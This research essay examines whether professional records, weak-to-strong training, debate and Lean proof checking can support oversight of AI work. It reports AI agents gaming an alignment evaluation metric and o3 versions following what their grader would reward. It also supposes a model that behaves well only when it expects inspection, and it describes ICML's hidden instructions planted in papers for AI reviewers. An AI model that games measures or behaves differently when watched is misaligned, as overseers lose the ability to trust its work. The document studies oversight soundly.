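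A date cut-off keeps AI out of the labels, but old records go out of date, and the model will still have to judge work written with AI. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that reviewers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, which worked tolerably well while good writing took effort but no longer works now that AI can supply good prose on demand. A model trained on reviews from 2020 may learn to reward polished prose, which is weak evidence of the quality of a paper written in 2026.

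Filters let developers use newer records. Bot filters like the one in SWE-PRBench remove comments from automated accounts, which wrote about half of all comments at the company that He and colleagues studied. But these filters don't catch model-written answers that people paste in under their own names.

Text detectors address that problem but disagree about text that mixes human and AI writing. On reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, *Sem-Detect (2026)* classified 5% as AI-generated and 61% as human-written but AI-polished. EditLens, the detector behind the 21% estimate, gave 24% and 32% for the same reviews. The true figures are unknown, so a developer who dropped every review that either detector labeled AI-generated might discard many sound judgments that people wrote and AI only polished.

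Provenance marks record, at the time of writing, how a text was made. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose AI use and holds them responsible for what the AI produces. Disclosure takes little effort, but it depends on honesty, and penalties for forbidden use give people a reason to hide it. ICML instead inserted invisible instructions into the papers covered by its ban on AI use, telling any AI model given the file to include two unusual phrases in its output. Kim and colleagues put the chance of one or more false alarms among roughly 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000. But the marks flagged only about 1.5% of those reviews, far below the 22.5% of reviewers who admitted using AI. A flag is therefore good evidence that a particular review used AI, but the marks catch so few cases that they are almost useless for cleaning a dataset.

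Auditing recent records against new expert labels works even if nobody can tell who wrote each record. Repeating the audit every year shows whether the error rate has changed, but small changes are expensive to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 20%, the audit needs about 900 expert labels from each year, which cost $14,400 at $16 each. The experts must also work without AI. Paying them doesn't ensure this, as the bans on paid contributors to *Soohak* showed, so a serious audit may need supervised sessions, which would cost more.

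## Whether professional records can oversee work beyond human experts

Checking records against new expert labels works only if the experts can tell good work from bad. There is a simple argument that records cannot help with work that no expert can judge:

1. Professional records contain human judgments.
2. A model trained on the records learns to reproduce those judgments.
3. A model that reproduces human judgments cannot correctly judge work that humans cannot.

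If all three statements were strictly true, a model trained on records could never oversee such work. But a model doesn't copy every judgment it's trained on, and some records are based on evidence that the original reviewers didn't have.

"Work that humans cannot judge" covers different situations. A proof may be too long for one mathematician to check but manageable for ten. Reviewers may all miss a bug that is obvious once somebody points to the line. The hardest case is a flaw that people could not confirm even when shown it.

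### Averaging out individual mistakes

Suppose 1,000 patients have similar notes that show kidney disease, and coders leave the disease out for a random 20% of them. A model can't predict which patients the coders will miss, so it gives each patient an 80% probability of having the code. If it marks everyone above 50%, it gets all 1,000 right, while the coders got 800.

Yin, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-Learned Codes from EHR Data Predict Hard Outcomes*, looked for this kind of improvement in 894,154 outpatient visits to the US veterans' health system. They trained a neural network on visits from 2018 to predict which of 200 groups of diagnosis codes each visit had received. Its inputs were the patient's demographics, medications, procedures and the topics in the clinical notes. They then used either the network's predictions or the assigned codes to forecast whether the patient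 would be hospitalized or die within 90 days, outcomes that don't depend on anyone's coding.

The network's predictions worked better than the assigned codes. Given one patient from 2019 who was hospitalized or died and one who had neither outcome, the best model gave the first a higher risk 78.3% of the time using the predictions and 72.4% using the codes. The predictions did better with all four types of model the researchers tried, and the advantage held across years and regions.

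It is less clear that the network did better because it corrected the coders' mistakes. The network gives a probability rather than a yes-or-no code, and Yin, Shao and colleagues point out that this probability may also reflect how ill the patient was. The medications and notes also contain information about risk that no diagnosis code includes. Turning the network's probabilities into yes-or-no codes before making the forecast would remove some of this advantage.

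In a more direct test of the network's accuracy, a physician read 100 charts for each of three groups of diseases, chosen because the network and the assigned codes disagreed most strongly on them. The physician agreed with the network in 58% to 68% of cases. This is modest evidence that the network was correcting errors, because only one physician read the charts and 58% of 100 could easily be chance.

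Averaging adds errors when most people make the same mistake. Suppose doctors overlook heart attacks in 80% of patients with an unusual set of symptoms. A model trained on their diagnosis codes will give such patients a 20% probability and flag none of them, so it will miss even the cases that the doctors caught. For work beyond all experts, most of the important errors would be shared mistakes like this, because nobody can see the flaw.

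Disagreement between experts doesn't reveal an error they share. If three reviewers score a paper 6, 7 and 8, they disagree by the same amount whether it deserves a 7 or a 3. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for a "student" model trained on labels from imperfect supervisors. They construct two situations such that each supervisor gives the same labels in both, however much data there is. Training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student less accurate than that supervisor in one situation and more accurate in the other. Without some correct labels, any method for telling the two situations apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

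The proof covers only simple, linear students, but a more complex student would have no more information about the truth. Li and Cai propose using a small set of correct labels to choose how much to trust each supervisor. The number of correct labels needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how their labels differ, not on the student's complexity. But experts can't supply correct labels for work beyond their ability.

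### Errors that come to light later

Some correct labels become available later as delayed judgments, which are records people make after more evidence comes in, such as retractions or "Fixes:" tags. The programmer who writes a "Fixes:" tag doesn't have to be smarter than the original reviewer, because a crash may have shown him where to look. A model trained to predict these tags from the original code could therefore become better than the reviewers. AI can already catch bugs that particular reviewers missed. Sashiko found about 53% of a set of kernel bugs that had all passed human review.

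But people did eventually find all of those bugs. Suppose an overseer catches 53% of the errors that people later discover, and that people ever discover 60% of all errors. Its true recall, the share of all errors that it catches, is

0.60 × 0.53 + 0.40 × u

where u is the share of the undiscovered errors that it catches. Nobody knows u, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the true recall lies anywhere between about 32% and 72%.

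| Share of errors ever discovered | Lowest possible recall | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 58% |
| 60% | 32% | 72% |
| 30% | 16% | 86% |

The width of the range equals the share of errors that nobody discovers, so testing the overseer on a million more errors of the kind people do find would not narrow it.

The 60% is also only an assumption. Two teams can estimate the real share by searching the same work independently. Suppose the first finds 50 errors, the second finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's errors, so its 40 errors are probably about 40% of the total. That puts the total at about 100, of which the teams together found 70. This estimate assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. If both teams overlook some errors for the same reason, the estimated total will be too low.

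If the overseer does no better on undiscovered errors than on discovered ones, its recall would be between 32% and 53%. This assumption is reasonable for a system that works much like a human reviewer. But a study of whether AI can find errors that people miss can't rely on it, because it presupposes the answer.

A better approach is to have experts check the errors the overseer reports in work with no known errors. Each confirmed report shows that it can find errors people had missed, and raises the lower limit. Confirming an error is often much easier than finding it. For example, a counterexample to a false theorem might take weeks to find and a minute to check. This extends oversight to errors that experts could not find by themselves, provided they can understand them once reported.

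### Training on weaker labels

A model might also learn the task that the labels were meant to teach instead of the mistakes in them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers tested this by using a small model in place of human supervisors and a large one in place of a future system more capable than people. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

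PGR = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy the large model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.5, and a student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to make confident predictions, which helps a model keep its own answer when a label is wrong. But the results were poor for reward modeling, the task closest to using professional records as a reward. The researchers called their methods proofs of concept and didn't recommend them for practical use.

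The usual explanation is that the large model, or student, already has the knowledge, and the labels mainly show it which question to answer. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a theory that the student improves on its supervisor when it cannot reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. Li and Cai give an example with two sets of supervisors that have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 with the set whose largest mistakes it cannot represent, and 6 with the other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers a complementary explanation, that the student and the supervisor have different knowledge, which training combines.

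These explanations are discouraging for professional records. A large language model is trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so it can probably represent human mistakes very well. If judges consistently overstate how closely a precedent supports them, the model can easily learn to do the same. The 2023 experiments also used questions that people can answer, and GPT-4 had probably been trained on a great deal of text about the same subjects. For work beyond experts, the model may have no such knowledge for the labels to bring out.

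Later results have been mixed. Mallen and Belrose studied how to divide a budget between good and poor labels, and found that encouraging confident predictions did little for their smaller models. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) got better results by leaving out weak labels that were likely to do harm. *Trust Functions* (2026) presents a method that nearly eliminates the loss from weak labels by learning which of them to trust. But the method uses the weak model's internal activity, and a court archive contains no comparable data about the judge.

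Work beyond human experts would probably differ from the archived records in both difficulty and subject matter. *Trust Functions* cites earlier work in which confidently wrong labels did far more damage when the new cases differed from the training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) adds that people may also supervise less reliably when the data are unfamiliar.

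The most impressive later score came from AI agents. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers spent seven days on the problem with small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. However, the agents could test their ideas on an evaluation server, and calculating a PGR requires knowing the correct answers. No such server would exist for work that no expert can judge. In a technical post on the study, Anthropic also reports that the agents gamed the measure in ways the researchers had not expected. The gains later vanished in production, according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

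*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a related approach called easy-to-hard generalization. Developers train an evaluator on easier problems and use it to supervise harder ones, assuming that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. Records with delayed judgments would allow a fairly direct test. A developer could train a code reviewer on simple kernel bugs and test it on the bugs that took experts longest to understand. Success would show that the skill extends to the hardest recorded cases, which would be encouraging but would not prove that it extends further.

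### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama's own method is for questions that cross several fields. A cardiologist, for example, may be certain that a patient's illness is not a heart problem without knowing what it is. In the method, each option in a multiple-choice question falls in one specialist's field. For each question, a randomly chosen specialist says whether the option in their field is correct. A yes identifies the correct answer, while a no rules out one option.

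The noes are enough to estimate a model's accuracy. A correct model never picks an option that a specialist has ruled out. With four options, a wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the one ruled out, so the model's true error rate is three times the rate at which it picks ruled-out options. If it does so on 10% of questions, it is wrong on about 30% and right on 70%. For K options, where h is the rate of picking ruled-out ones, the estimated accuracy is

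A = 1 − (K − 1)h

A "no" label gives less information than a full answer, so the method needs more of them. Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (K − 2)/A "no" labels, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. That is about four when there are four options and the model is right 70% of the time, but 71 when there are 16 options and it is right 20% of the time.

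On medical exam questions, 300 noes gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.7% for GPT-5-nano, the same as its accuracy on the full set. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, the average was only a point too low, but estimates from three samples had a standard deviation of 12 points. Combining the noes with ordinary labels gave steadier estimates. Noes also guided an automatic search for better AI agents, and the resulting agents outperformed hand-designed ones on three tests. Some of that gain may have come from the search itself, regardless of label quality.

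No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the "no" answers from answer keys, so they were always correct, but real specialists would sometimes reject a case that belongs to their field. If every specialist says no to a question, their answers don't show which option is correct, so a model with the same blind spot as the specialists would score as well as one that got the question right.

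Professional records already contain many judgments of this type. A specialist may rule out a disease in a patient's notes, and Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama suggest asking engineers to confirm that a bug is not in their part of a product. But doctors refer patients to the specialist who seems most likely to help, not to one picked at random, so the options specialists rule out are the plausible ones. A model is also more likely to choose these options when it is wrong, so the formula would probably underestimate its accuracy.

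If the questioning is random and the specialists are reliable, the method can evaluate work that no single expert could judge. Somebody must still be competent to judge each option, so the method can't evaluate work beyond the competence of the whole profession.

### Debate between AI systems

Ye and Benton note that debate is a method for work that is too difficult for any human to supervise. It doesn't need an archive of past judgments. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge picks the more convincing side. If one system presents a calculation with 1,000 steps and the other objects to step 612, the judge needs to check only that step. The judge can reach the right answer without being able to follow the whole calculation, as long as an honest debater can always point to a false step and the judge can always check a single step.

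Real disputes may not meet either condition. A forecast can go wrong because of many slightly doubtful assumptions, none of which is clearly false. The judge may not understand the disputed step and could then side with the more fluent speaker. Both systems may also miss the same flaw, especially if they are copies of one model. Researchers could use professional records to help test the judge by restaging disputes that later evidence has settled, but only disputes that people eventually understood.

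### Machine-checked proof

Mathematicians can check some work without relying on anyone's judgment of the argument. They can write a proof as code in Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, and a program then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and results already proved. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to the "trust bottleneck" that arises because no researcher can personally check every result.

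On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 problems, far more than mathematicians could review quickly. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By October 10, it had also repaired 14 others (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

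These 17 manuscripts are only the ones in which somebody found an error within four days, so they don't give an error rate for the collection. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. Lean would not have accepted a proof that depended on the wrong sign, however convincing the surrounding text.

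A formal proof can greatly reduce what people have to read. One of the manuscripts takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a certain region. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of the theorem is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function. A mathematician who reads those nine lines knows what the computer has proved, even if they cannot follow the proof.

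The argument about imitation doesn't apply to checking proofs with Lean, because Lean doesn't learn from human judgments. Developers can also use Lean as a verifier in training, which avoids over-optimizing against a reward model's mistakes about whether a proof is valid.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. The code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a program that treated "has Lean code" as a label for "main theorem proved" would mislabel about 13% of these theorems.

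Checking the statement is usually much easier than checking the proof, but it can still be a large job. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of code define the terms in its statement, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial definitions. Checking also requires running the code. For Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

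Few professions can copy this method. Programmers can state some requirements formally, such as that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, but nobody can formally state that a legal memo gives good advice or that a patient had a heart attack. Even in mathematics, a valid proof can be pointless, and reviewers still have to judge whether a result matters. Peer-review records could help train models to make that judgment, while Lean checks correctness.

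### Tasks without records and errors without traces

Some future work will have no existing profession to supply expert records. If thousands of AI agents run a company's operations together, someone should check whether their combined actions stay within their instructions, but no archive of such judgments exists. The records of auditors and accident investigators may be the nearest substitute. Nobody knows how well a model trained on them would do this work. Training on citation signals from court opinions improved a model's reading of newspaper comments by only seven points, and going from court opinions to comments is a much smaller step than going from audits and accident investigations to overseeing AI agents.

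Other errors can't be detected from any single case. Suppose an AI adviser's recommendations reduce each client's annual return by half a percentage point. No client will notice, so no complaint or correction will enter the record. If people discover none of these errors, the formula for recall gives a range from 0% to 100%.

A randomized trial could still reveal the loss by comparing clients who follow the AI's advice with clients who don't. If returns typically vary by 15 percentage points between clients, the trial would need about 14,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would show that something was wrong with the advice even if no expert could explain the problem, though it wouldn't identify which recommendations were wrong. Trials are less useful when the harm takes decades to appear or happens only once.

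A model could also behave well only where records exist. Later versions of o3 increasingly followed what they had been taught their grader would reward, so a model could plausibly learn which kinds of work get graded. It might write careful code for projects with strict review and careless code for private scripts nobody reads. It would then score well on every test based on review records, and adding more records from the same projects would not reveal the problem.

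As a precaution, experts can inspect a random sample of the work that normally goes unrecorded. If the model misbehaves in 1% of those tasks, about 300 inspections give a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. At $16 each, they would cost $4,800, and thorough inspections would cost more. This works only if the experts can recognize the misbehavior and the model can't tell which tasks they will inspect. If it can tell, even thousands of inspections might find nothing.
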